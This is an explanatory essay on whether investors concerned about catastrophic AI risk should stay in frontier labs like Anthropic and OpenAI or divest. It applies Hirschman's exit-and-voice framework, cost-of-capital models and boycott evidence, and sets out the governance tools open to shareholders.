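# Engage or divest: whether influential investors should stay in risky AI labs

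## Investors in frontier AI labs and their choice between staying and leaving

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Some investors in these labs believe the technology could cause a catastrophe, for instance if people lost control of a system more capable than themselves. They have to decide whether to stay and press for caution or leave. In October 2026 Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, who oversees pension funds with a small private holding in Anthropic, asked the company to pause its planned share listing, according to Digital Journal's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026). The alternative was to sell the holding. The choice is partly economic, since losing an investor's money may or may not affect a lab. It is also ethical, because some people think it is wrong to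 own part of a dangerous enterprise even when staying would help.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for this choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who asked in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) what people do when a firm, organisation or state they rely on gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, as when a customer changes brands, a member quits or a shareholder sells. Or they can stay and complain, vote or organise, which he called voice. Managers can see exit in figures such as falling sales, but they have to guess the reason for it. People who use voice give their reasons, but this takes time and achieves little unless somebody in charge listens.

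For an investor, exit means selling shares, declining to join new funding rounds or giving up a role. Voice means trying to change the company while staying invested, by talking, voting, sitting on the board or setting conditions. The investment industry calls organised voice "engagement" and exit on moral or political grounds "divestment", which investors usually announce.

Hirschman's less obvious point was that easy exit can weaken voice. He had watched the Nigerian railways fail to improve even as they lost freight to trucks. The shippers who cared most about service, and would have complained loudest, were the first to switch. The railways kept the customers who put up with bad service, and public money covered the losses. Hirschman saw the same thing happen to public schools when the parents most concerned about quality took their children out. The worry for AI labs is that if every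 investor who fears a catastrophe sells as soon as that fear becomes serious, the remaining owners will be the ones who fear it least, and none of them will raise the subject. But an investor who can never leave is easy to ignore, and Hirschman thought voice worked best when people could exit but were slow to do so.

Hirschman used "loyalty" to describe what makes members slow to leave an organisation. A loyal member stays longer than self-interest alone would justify and tries to put things right. Hirschman also saw a danger in loyalty when an organisation's harm reaches former members as well as present ones. A member of such an organisation can always reason that things would be worse without him, and this reasoning sounds more persuasive as the organisation gets worse. Hirschman had in mind the American officials who opposed the Vietnam war from inside the government and did not resign.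 An investor in a frontier lab is in much the same position, because someone who sells every share still has to live in a world with the lab's models in it.

The scheme fits shareholders less well than it fits customers. A company loses revenue when a customer leaves, but a shareholder who sells only passes the share to somebody else, which may hardly affect the company.

### Ways of leaving a lab

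"Leaving" covers several different acts, and a lab loses something different in each case.

Investors sell existing shares to one another in the secondary market, so the company receives nothing. When Anthropic's listing closed in November, earlier shareholders had sold 23.6 million shares, and none of the proceeds went to the company (Anthropic, 2026). In the same offering, Anthropic sold 1.1 billion new shares in the primary market and received about $91.6 billion before costs. A seller also gives up any votes attached to the shares, quite possibly to a buyer who cares less about safety. Selling shares in a private lab can be difficult, because private companies commonly reserve the right to approve transfers.

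An investor who declines to join a new funding round withholds money that would have reached the lab. The investor keeps their existing stake, though it shrinks as a percentage when the lab issues shares to others. They also keep any board seat or contract rights that do not depend on joining the round. An investor can therefore exit in this way and still try to influence the lab.

An investor that gives up a board seat keeps its money in the lab but can no longer see what the lab is doing. Investors can do this for reasons unrelated to conscience. In 2024, Microsoft gave up its non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board while competition regulators were looking at the partnership, but it kept its stake.

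Only investors that also supply a lab's computing power can withdraw it. Doing so would probably hurt the lab sooner than any other step, since it cannot train or run its models without data centres. But contracts stand in the way, and the supplier would lose a large customer. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports, from Microsoft's quarterly filing, that OpenAI brought the company $10 billion of revenue in the quarter that ended on September 30, 2026, about 11 percent of its total. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over ten years, according to *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026).

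### Who the influential investors are

An investor is influential here if its stake, contract rights, board role or reputation could change a lab's decisions. Influence does not depend on the investor's size alone.

Cloud and chip companies have some of the largest holdings. Amazon was due to own 14.7 percent of Anthropic after the listing and Google 13.7 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Anthropic then sold more shares than planned, which will have lowered both figures slightly. Amazon also holds notes that it can convert into shares, and Technopolis News put its stake at 23.8 percent if it converted them all. In a private sale alongside the listing, seven suppliers, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of stock. These very large holdings carry little formal power, because the partners' shares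 have no ordinary votes and the founders' company has 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

The cloud companies instead have commercial leverage over Anthropic. Sales through cloud providers' marketplaces made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and EconoTimes quotes Anthropic describing Amazon, Google and Microsoft as investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors. Microsoft is the comparable investor in OpenAI. It held about 27 percent, counting securities convertible into shares, and had paid in $11.8 billion of a promised $13 billion by March 31, 2026, according to om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026).

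SoftBank, the Japanese technology group, has an unusually large stake in one lab for a company whose main business is investing. It has put $64.6 billion into OpenAI for roughly 13 percent, a holding that it valued at $99.6 billion, according to *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* (Singh, 2026). SoftBank has also taken a $10 billion loan with safeguards tied to those shares, and has committed billions to data centres that it expects OpenAI to use. It would lose a lot of money if it issued a public warning that lowered the value of the shares. Venture firms and sovereign wealth funds usually hold much less of any one lab. Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority, for example, were among many investors in Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025.

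Some backers funded AI labs because they were worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long warned about AI, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned with catastrophic risks, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a board seat as part of the arrangement. Such backers bring less money than a cloud company, but other people concerned about safety recognise their names. The OpenAI Foundation is also a philanthropy, but it controls OpenAI's commercial arm. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the foundation held $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares. The foundation can give instructions where other investors have to persuade, but its wealth is invested in the company it would be restraining.

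Public pension funds have little financial leverage over frontier labs. New York City held less than $10 million in Anthropic through private markets, according to a CNBC report relayed in *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO* by the Chinese news service 华尔街见闻. That is a negligible stake in a company worth about a trillion dollars. Such funds' influence comes from their public standing and from acting together. In May 2026, New York City Comptroller Levine, his New York State counterpart and the head of California's largest public pension fund wrote jointly to SpaceX, which also develops AI models, to object to its reported governance plans. Their combined assets exceed $1 trillion, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Raise Alarm on Reports of Proposed SpaceX IPO Governance* (2026).

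Pension funds also find it hardest to leave. Caldecott (2026) points out in *What do investors believe about AI?* that seven companies deep in AI, including Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, make up about a fifth of the MSCI World, a share index that many funds copy. A fund that sold its stake of a few million dollars in a lab but kept its index holdings would still own a good deal of that lab through Amazon and Google.

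### Why people call these labs risky

Many of the warnings come from the labs themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt work on frontier AI. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reported this statement alongside news of the company's $65 billion funding round. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the whole industry to slow down. In September, people inside Anthropic said publicly that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity (Peck, 2026, *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*).

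The tone changes in the documents written for shareholders. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who has worried about AI catastrophe for years, closely read the parts of Anthropic's October registration statement that he thought relevant. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the statement mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary engineering, and makes recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its own successors, central to the business plan. Anthropic has since amended the statement, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, mentions new text on AI safety in the revised version.

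Most investors seem unmoved by the danger, so a worried investor has few allies among the other shareholders. Peck asked an analyst at the rating agency S&P whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, and the analyst said "No". An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence told her that the danger might even help sales, because companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. Others disagreed, and some feared that talk of doom would lead the government to become a part-owner.

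### How far the fossil-fuel case carries over

Much of the research and campaigning on whether to engage or divest concerns oil, gas and coal companies. These companies resemble AI labs in that people outside the company bear much of the harm, which economists call an externality. *Exit vs. Voice*, by Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, compares the two strategies using pollution as its example. In its model, a shareholder with a small piece of many companies loses almost nothing when one of them gives up a profitable but dirty technology, and so can vote for the public good. A large shareholder loses much more and will be too reluctant to do so. If the reasoning holds for AI, Amazon and SoftBank have worse incentives to ask for caution than someone with a small stake through a pension fund, though they have far better access to the people who run the labs.

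Oil companies and AI labs pose different kinds of harm, though. Each tonne of carbon dioxide adds to a problem scientists can measure, and an investor can ask an oil company for a target and check it every year. An AI catastrophe may never happen, but it could come with little warning, and informed people disagree widely about the odds. Investors in a lab have no agreed yearly figure for judging whether engagement is working. They could stay for a decade, reassured, and turn out to be wrong, or they could leave over a danger that never existed.

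Oil also has many more producers than frontier AI, and governments own some of the largest, which puts them out of private shareholders' reach. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so changing one changes a good part of the field. But these companies watch each other closely. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic will accept outside evaluators by itself but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. An investor who persuades one lab to wait may only give a rival the lead.

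Anthropic depends more on new money than established oil companies do, since they largely pay for drilling out of earnings and return cash to shareholders. It had $895.4 billion of commitments to buy computing power by the time of its amended filing, and it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo. This gives investors some leverage, but less than it might seem, at least in the short run. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, with positive cash flow in the first half of the year. With the roughly $118 billion of new money from the listing and the private sale, the company has a little over a quarter of what it has committed to spend. The rest has to come from revenue or further investors, and buyers at the listing were keen enough to pay $83 a share, above the planned range's upper limit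 of $78.

The last large difference is AI's possible benefits, which make a simple campaign against the industry harder to justify. The world can get energy without coal. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reported that Amodei told prospective shareholders that AI done right could bring an "age of miracles", in which people solve problems that have defeated them for millennia, and that the company had to manage the risks carefully. Amodei was selling shares when he said this, but an investor who sees even a modest chance of large gains in medicine or science would rather the labs proceed carefully than close, and has some reason to care which lab leads.

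### A hypothetical investor

A hypothetical fund owns 8 percent of a private frontier lab and has one seat on its board. The lab is raising $20 billion and has asked the fund for $1 billion of it. The fund's managers think the lab is somewhat more careful than its rivals but could still do terrible harm.

Suppose the lab is worth $180 billion before the new money arrives and $200 billion afterwards. The fund's existing 8 percent stake is worth $14.4 billion, many times the $1 billion it is considering investing. If the fund declines and others supply the full $20 billion, its share falls to 7.2 percent. If it invests the $1 billion, its share falls to 7.7 percent. It would have to invest $1.6 billion to stay at 8 percent.

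The fund's managers could invest in the round, with or without conditions. They could also refuse and keep the fund's board seat, and its director would still vote at the next meeting. The lab would then be $1 billion short unless another investor stepped in. Finally, they could sell the whole stake for about $14.4 billion, if the lab allowed it and they found a buyer. The sale would not change how much money the lab has.

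## What selling shares or refusing new money does to a lab

The hypothetical fund's sale of its stake would not take any money from the lab, but it could hurt the lab by lowering the share price. If many holders want to sell and few people want to buy, the sellers have to accept less. At a lower share price, the lab must sell a larger stake to raise the same sum from new investors. Economists call this a higher cost of capital, meaning that the company must offer investors a higher return. A data centre that should earn 11 percent a year is worth building if capital costs 10 percent but not if it costs 12, so a company builds less when its cost of capital rises.

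Refusing to buy new shares affects a lab more directly than selling existing ones, but somebody else may supply the money. The effect of either depends on how readily other investors step in, which economists have studied mostly for publicly traded shares.

### How a boycott could lower the share price

*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) uses risk to explain why a company's share price might fall when shareholders sell for moral reasons, even though its expected profits haven't changed. In the model, green investors refuse to hold polluting companies, so investors with no objection have to hold all of those companies' shares. They end up with more money in polluters than they would otherwise choose, and they accept the extra risk only at a discount. The discount raises the polluters' cost of capital.

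A polluter in this model can win back green investors by cleaning up, and does so if the benefit of cheaper capital is greater than the cost of reform. The result depends heavily on how much money green investors control. Heinkel and colleagues found, using figures they considered realistic, that green investors would need more than 20 percent of all funds before even one polluter reformed. Evidence at the time indicated that green investors held 10 percent or less.

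For a frontier lab, reform might mean holding back a model for several months, which would be expensive. Anthropic's revenue run rate (its recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose by $10 billion in October 2026, to $81 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026). A boycott would have to push the share price down a long way before a company growing that fast gained by waiting. Probably well over 20 percent of investors would therefore have to take part to make a lab slow down.

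### Working out the size of the effect

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimated how much a boycott of listed shares raises the cost of capital. They divide the stock market into companies that some investors avoid and companies that everyone is willing to hold. Their formula gives the rise in the avoided companies' cost of capital relative to the others':

rise in cost of capital ≈ MRP × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

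| Symbol | Meaning | Value used |
|---|---|---|
| MRP | Market risk premium: the extra yearly return that investors expect from shares over safe assets | 6 percent |
| V | The avoided companies' share of the stock market's value | 27 percent |
| γ | The share of all invested wealth that belongs to people who refuse to hold these companies | 2 percent |
| ρ | Correlation between the returns of the avoided companies and the rest: 1 if they always move together, 0 if they are unrelated | 0.93 |

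The fraction γ/(1 − γ) is the ratio of investors who leave to those who stay and take up their shares. If 2 percent leave, it is 0.02 divided by 0.98, or about 0.0204, so the others have little to absorb. The last term measures how much of the avoided companies' risk is unique to them. With a correlation of 0.93, it is about 0.135. The two groups of shares behave so similarly that ordinary investors lose almost nothing by swapping one for the other, so they need only a tiny discount to do it.

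Multiplying the four terms gives roughly 0.000044, which Berk and van Binsbergen express as 0.44 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A company that had to offer investors 10 percent a year before the boycott would have to offer about 10.0044 percent after it.

The strategy still has little effect with different inputs. Industry groups that represent such investors give the highest estimates of γ, around 33 percent, which produce an effect of 10.6 basis points. If investors avoid a narrower set of companies, making up 18 percent of the market and having a correlation of 0.8 with the rest, the effect is 0.79 basis points. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that the objectors would need more than 80 percent of the market's wealth to make a significant difference. At 80 percent, the formula gives an effect of a little under 0.9 percentage points.

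A single frontier lab is a much smaller target than a quarter of the stock market, and its shares are probably more volatile than average. The full formula also multiplies by the ratio of the avoided shares' variance to the market's. Berk and van Binsbergen could drop that factor because the two variances were about equal in their data. Suppose a listed lab makes up 2 percent of the market, its shares are three times as volatile as the market, and their correlation with other shares is only 0.6. Its variance is then nine times the market's, which multiplies the effect by nine. If 2 percent of investors refuse to hold the lab, its cost of capital still rises by only about 1.4 basis points, because the lab is a small part of what everyone else owns. If 10 percent refuse, the rise is nearly 8 basis points.

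These inputs are only illustrative, and the formula assumes that the remaining investors learn nothing from the departure. If a respected shareholder's exit convinced others that the lab was dangerous or badly run, they might sell too, and the price could fall much further.

### What happened when investors did boycott companies

In the 1970s and 1980s, American universities, churches and public pension funds sold shares in companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan tested whether the campaign had hurt those companies in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (1999). They compared share prices around announcements, such as new sanctions laws or a company's decision to withdraw, with the prices that overall market movements would have predicted. If investors had expected the boycott to raise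 the companies' cost of capital, the share prices should have dropped.

An event study of the South African boycott found little discernible effect on companies and banks with South African operations or on South Africa's financial markets. According to the study, investors seemed to have seen the boycott as a "sideshow". There was weak evidence that institutions held more of a company's shares once it had left South Africa, as the theory would predict. However, event studies only pick up news that surprises investors, and the South African campaign built up over many years. Prices could have adjusted slowly, between the dates the study examined. The study also can't show whether the campaign put political pressure on the South African government.

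Berk and van Binsbergen tested more recent data by following American companies as they entered or left FTSE4Good, a share index that screens companies on social and environmental grounds, between 2002 and 2021. Entering the index raised a company's share price by 0.24 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This is what their formula predicts, but the pressure was very weak. The largest fund that tracks the index held about $12 billion in 2021, in a stock market worth about $50 trillion. The test is therefore weak evidence of what a much larger boycott would do.

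Other researchers have found larger effects. Shares in tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies have earned more than their risk seems to justify, and a higher return for investors means a higher cost of capital for the company. Luo and Balvers (2015), in *Social Screens and Systematic Boycott Risk*, attributed this extra return to investors who shun such shares. They found a substantial effect and argued that lawsuits, lack of investor attention and difficulty in trading the shares could not readily explain it. The effect also spread to companies outside the boycott, presumably because their shares move with the boycotted ones.

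A more recent study, *Climate Capitalists* (2023) by Niels Gormsen, Kilian Huber and Sangmin Oh, used the cost of capital that managers reported to investors. Before 2016, green and polluting companies reported about the same figure. Afterwards, as sustainable investing grew, green companies reported a figure about one percentage point lower, on average, than polluting companies did. That difference is more than 200 times Berk and van Binsbergen's central estimate. Some large energy companies also began to apply a lower rate to their greener divisions.

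Part of that gap may have other causes. Climate policy changed over the same years, and investors may have wanted compensation for the risk that new laws would hurt polluters. But managers use these rates to decide what to build, so a manager who thinks capital has become more expensive will turn down projects even if the market has barely moved. *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2024) lists nine studies, including this one, that suggest climate-minded investors have already changed companies' financing costs. It calls that conclusion contentious because other investors may have bought what the climate-minded ones sold.

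Even the larger estimate gives an investor only limited reason to think that selling shares in an AI lab would affect it. By Hartzmark and Shue's figures, sustainable investing covered $30 trillion of assets worldwide in 2022. No group of investors on that scale refuses to own frontier labs.

### What companies do when money gets dearer

If a boycott did raise a lab's cost of capital, the lab would probably do less, but it might also take less care with the work it continued. Hartzmark and Shue examined the equivalent problem with pollution, using data on listed companies from 2002 to 2020. They sorted the companies into five groups by greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of revenue, and the dirtiest fifth emitted 261 times as much per dollar as the cleanest.

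Hartzmark and Shue then looked at emissions in the year after a company's shares had done well or badly, since a company finds it easier to raise money after a good year. When a dirty company's shares had returned 10 percent, it went on to cut emissions by about 8 tons per million dollars of revenue, which is more than the 5 or so tons per million that the average clean company emits in total. Losses had the opposite effect. Because cleaner production might itself have pushed up the shares, they repeated the test with the returns of other companies in the same industry, which one company's emissions should hardly affect, and found the same pattern. They also used direct estimates of the cost of capital and found that a rise of one percentage point went with about 6 more tons per million dollars of revenue. Clean companies' emissions barely changed.

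Their explanation is that a higher cost of capital makes early profits more attractive. In their simple model, a project is worth C/(r − g), where C is next year's cash, r is the cost of capital and g is the yearly growth rate of the cash. For example, a dirty project might pay $10 million every year, while a clean one pays $5 million next year and 5 percent more each year after that. If capital costs 10 percent, each is worth $100 million. If capital costs 12 percent, the dirty project is worth about $83 million and the clean one about $71 million, so the company now prefers the dirty project even though only the cost of capital has changed.

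Safety work at an AI lab may resemble the clean project. Research into why models misbehave costs money now, and its commercial benefits are uncertain and distant, while a new product can bring in revenue within weeks. A lab short of money might cut the research and rush the product. Nobody has tested this on AI labs, however. They also differ in an important way, because much of the danger from a frontier lab comes from how capable its models are, and a richer lab can train more capable ones. Cheap capital could pay for more safety research while also increasing the need for it.

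Hartzmark and Shue acknowledge that if capital becomes expensive enough, a polluting company shrinks and its total emissions fall, even though it pollutes more for each dollar it earns. An investor who wants less frontier AI could welcome a lab shrinking in this way. One who expects somebody to build these systems anyway, and wants it done carefully, has more reason to worry about what a lab short of money would cut first.

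### The FTX estate's sale of its Anthropic shares

The clearest case of a large shareholder leaving a frontier lab is the sale of FTX's stake in Anthropic, which was made to repay creditors rather than for ethical reasons. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent donor to work on AI risk, had put about $500 million into Anthropic before going bankrupt in November 2022. In March 2024, the people managing the bankruptcy agreed to sell roughly two-thirds of the stake for $884 million. An investment company owned by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund Mubadala took the largest part, about $500 million. The other buyers included the trading firm Jane Street, the Ford Foundation and funds run by Fidelity. The bankruptcy estate sold the rest in June for about $452 million.

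The shares passed to new owners, and Anthropic received none of the $1.3 billion. The company could still raise new money, and Amazon completed a $4 billion investment in it in the same month that the estate agreed to the first sale. This is only one case, and buyers knew that the owner was bankrupt and had to sell, so they had no reason to see the sale as a judgment on Anthropic's conduct. Investors might have reacted differently if a solvent shareholder had left and said the company was dangerous.

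The sale also changed little about who controlled Anthropic. Berk and van Binsbergen expect that when a concerned shareholder sells, the votes pass to someone less concerned, but FTX's shares had no voting rights.

### How frontier labs raise money

The estimates so far assume a stock market with very many buyers, each holding a small piece of everything. But frontier labs have mostly raised money privately, in a few very large primary rounds. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. OpenAI raised $15 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to a CNBC report relayed in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Anthropic's listing and private sale that month were larger.

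Few investors can put in several billion dollars, so a refusal could in principle leave a lab short of money, but Anthropic's listing showed no sign of a shortfall. A week before the shares began trading, investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were for sale, The Straits Times reported. If half of those orders had been withdrawn, investors would still have wanted about three times as many shares as were for sale. Bankers were telling would-be buyers that existing backers would come first and that some buyers would get less than they expected.

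Orders can exaggerate demand, because investors who expect to receive only part of what they ask for tend to ask for more. But even if two-thirds of the orders were inflated demand, the rest were enough to buy every share twice. Some investors were already offering others part of the shares they hoped to receive. If a worried investor had stayed out of that listing, other buyers would almost certainly have replaced nearly all of the money.

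A refusal could also force the lab to sell its new shares at a lower price, but at current valuations the loss would be small. OpenAI sold about 1.2 percent of itself for its $15 billion. If it had needed to cut the price by a tenth to find buyers, it would have had to sell about 1.3 percent to raise the same amount.

Finding a replacement investor is less certain at other times and for younger companies. FTX supplied most of Anthropic's $580 million round in 2022, and if it had declined, Anthropic would have had to find that money elsewhere. Jaan Tallinn had led the previous round, of $124 million, when there were even fewer backers. A worried investor's refusal probably mattered far more then than in 2026. Investors' enthusiasm can also disappear quickly. The Straits Times reported that in the same week investors were competing for Anthropic shares, they were pulling back from Nvidia, the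 main maker of AI chips, after its chief executive left over reports about his private life.

Suppliers of computing power are harder to replace than other investors. Semafor reported in 2023 that much of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI was cloud computing instead of cash. Nvidia agreed to buy about $10 billion of shares in Anthropic's private sale, and Anthropic has committed tens of billions of dollars to deals for access to Nvidia's chips. Some of the money therefore returns to the investor as sales. This gives a supplier a reason to invest even when the shares look expensive, which makes it easier for labs to raise money. But if a supplier refused to provide chips or data centres, a bank loan could not replace them. The lab would need another company with spare capacity, and new data centres take a long time to build.

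Berk and van Binsbergen also distinguish projects that other investors want to fund from those they don't. If a project looks profitable, others will fund it, so one investor's refusal changes little. An investor has more effect by funding a project that would lose money and so wouldn't otherwise happen. By this reasoning, someone worried about AI might achieve more by spending $1 billion on safety research that no company will pay for than by withholding $1 billion from a popular lab.

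### What refusing $1 billion would do

The hypothetical lab wants $20 billion, including $1 billion from the fund. Suppose that it spends $20 billion a year more than it earns, or about $55 million a day. If the fund refuses, the delay depends on how much of the missing money other investors supply:

delay = money refused × (1 − replacement rate) ÷ rate of spending

| Replacement rate | Money still missing | Delay |
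|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | None | None |
| 90 percent | $100 million | Just under 2 days |
| 50 percent | $500 million | About 9 days |

If nobody replaced any of the withheld money, the delay would be about 18 days. A lab that spent more slowly would be delayed longer. One spending $5 billion a year would lose about a week if other investors replaced 90 percent of the money, and about five weeks if they replaced 50 percent.

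These figures show how much spending the missing money would have covered, but a model's release date may not move by the same amount. The lab could borrow, hire fewer people or start its next funding round nine days sooner. It might keep funding its largest training run and cut something else, perhaps safety work. The delay could also be longer than the table shows if a shortfall at the wrong moment made the lab lose its place in a queue for scarce chips. For most refusals of this size, though, a delay of days seems more likely than one of months.

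Investors can do more by refusing together. If investors who would have supplied $8 billion of the round all declined and others replaced half of it, the lab would be $4 billion short, or about 73 days of spending. The replacement rate would probably also fall as the group grew, because the lab would run out of the most eager replacements and have to offer better terms to attract others. Rivals would not slow down unless the same investors refused to fund them too.

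### Does a careful investor displace a careless one?

Some worried investors use the replacement argument to defend joining a funding round. If others would supply the money anyway, they say, their investment gives the lab nothing extra. In a round fixed at $20 billion, the fund's $1 billion replaces $1 billion from another investor, quite possibly one who does not care about safety. The lab raises the same amount, and a more careful owner holds whatever votes or access come with the shares.

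But the size of a round is often not fixed, and a lab that finds more willing buyers may sell more shares. Anthropic did this in its November public offering, from which it and its co-founders had sought up to $64.4 billion. They raised $81 billion, as The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026) reported, and the banks then used their option to buy another 147 million shares from the company, bringing the total to $93.5 billion. The final price was only about 6 percent above the top of the planned range, so most of the increase came from selling additional shares. Some buyers therefore gave Anthropic more money to spend instead of displacing other buyers.

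The more of the fund's money other investors would replace, the less its investment enlarges the round. Suppose the fund's $1 billion would displace $700 million from other investors and make the round $300 million larger. If the fund refused, others would replace 70 percent of its money. If it joined, the extra $300 million would pay for about five and a half days of the lab's spending. The fund cannot consistently assume full replacement to defend the investment and then assume low replacement to claim that the lab needs the money and will have to listen. If others would replace nearly all the money, investing does little harm, but threatening to withhold the money also gives the fund little influence. Its influence would then have to come from its votes, contract terms or reputation. Whether others' readiness to invest also excuses the fund morally is a separate question.

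An investor who wants influence without giving the lab more money can also buy existing shares on the secondary market. Berk and van Binsbergen recommend that socially minded investors do this and use the votes. By their formula, such a purchase hardly changes the lab's cost of capital. It gives the investor influence only if the shares come with some power, and the shares FTX held did not.

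## How shareholders change a company from within

Besides voting, an investor can influence a lab in ways that range from an occasional meeting with its executives to a contract that lets the investor withhold money. Most of these methods give the investor little power to force the company to act, even when they offer a good chance to persuade it.

### What each instrument can compel

Shareholders cannot force a company to change through private talks, but executives listen to large shareholders because they may need those shareholders' support later. Both sides can also change their minds without public embarrassment. But talks have become riskier for the largest shareholders in US companies. In February 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, warned that investors with more than 5 percent of a listed company might have to make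 much fuller disclosures if they pressed management for changes, for example by tying their votes for directors to a particular policy. BlackRock and Vanguard, two of the largest fund managers, briefly paused their meetings with companies.

A public letter can embarrass a company, but the company can still ignore it. The pension funds that wrote to SpaceX in May 2026 asked for either one vote per share or an expiry date for shares with extra votes, according to the NYC Comptroller. They also asked for a chair who was not the chief executive and an end to compulsory arbitration of shareholders' claims. SpaceX's June 3 filing made none of these changes, according to *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter from the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors.

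Shareholder proposals put a request to a vote at a listed company's annual meeting. In the United States nearly all of them are advisory, so the board can refuse even if a majority votes in favour. A large vote in favour is still awkward for directors who need re-election. Few proposals win a majority. Broccardo and colleagues cite figures showing that 3 percent of environmental and social proposals did so in 2016 and 20 percent in the first half of 2021. Support has fallen since.

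Shareholders can change who runs the company by voting on its directors. Voting against a director often fails to remove them, because many boards can refuse the resignation of a director who loses an uncontested election. Investors can do more by nominating their own candidates. In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment firm that owned about 0.02 percent of the oil company ExxonMobil, persuaded larger shareholders to elect three of its candidates to ExxonMobil's twelve-member board.

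Some investors in private companies have a contractual right to appoint a director or send an observer to board meetings. An observer reads the papers and can speak but not vote, and the directors can usually ask an observer to leave for sensitive items. A director has one vote, so if the hypothetical fund's director sits on a board of seven, the other six can approve a risky release over the fund's objection. But the director can ask for the safety test results before the vote and put the objection on record. Directors must generally serve the company and its shareholders as a whole, even if one investor appointed them. What they learn can make it harder for that investor to sell its shares, since trading on inside information is illegal.

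Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal purpose besides profit. Its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its purpose of developing AI responsibly, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This duty gives some legal protection to a director who votes to delay a profitable model.

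Shareholders can sue if directors fail to do this balancing. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, they must own 2 percent of the company to sue, or $2 million in shares if the company is listed and that is less. Many pension funds could therefore bring a case against Anthropic. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation without listed shares, so its shareholders would need the full 2 percent, worth about $25 billion at its November valuation. Such a case would be hard to win, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision in which they have no personal interest. The threat of a lawsuit might make directors document their reasons, but it probably wouldn't make them stop a training run.

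A veto lets an investor block a decision without winning a vote. Venture investors can often veto a sale of the company, a change to its charter or a new class of shares that ranks above theirs. These rights don't ordinarily cover the decision to train or release a model, and they usually end when a company lists its shares. An investor who wanted a veto over training or release would have to negotiate it while the lab was still private and needed the money.

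An investor's most forceful tool is to put conditions on its next payment, if the lab needs that money and can't easily replace it. The chip maker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in stages, as the delivery and use of its chips reached agreed milestones (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). An investor worried about safety could write the same kind of contract with different milestones, such as an outside evaluation before each new model. These conditions work only until the money is paid. AMD paid $2.5 billion of its commitment when Anthropic listed, and Google paid $10 billion that it had earlier promised as conditional financing, so Anthropic no longer has to meet any conditions to get that money.

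### How US rules on proposals have changed

A small shareholder in a listed lab can usually raise a subject formally only through a shareholder proposal. Under thresholds that the SEC set in 2020, a shareholder can submit one after holding $2,000 of shares for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one. Someone who bought Anthropic shares at the November 2026 listing would have to wait until at least November 2027 to submit one.

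The SEC has made it easier for companies to leave proposals off the ballot. Companies can exclude proposals about ordinary business, but guidance from 2021 allowed for exceptions when a proposal raised an important social issue. SEC staff withdrew that guidance in February 2025, and the issue now has to be significant for the particular company. A proposal on AI catastrophe might still pass this test at Anthropic, whose registration statement warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A proposal to change a particular product would be easier to exclude.

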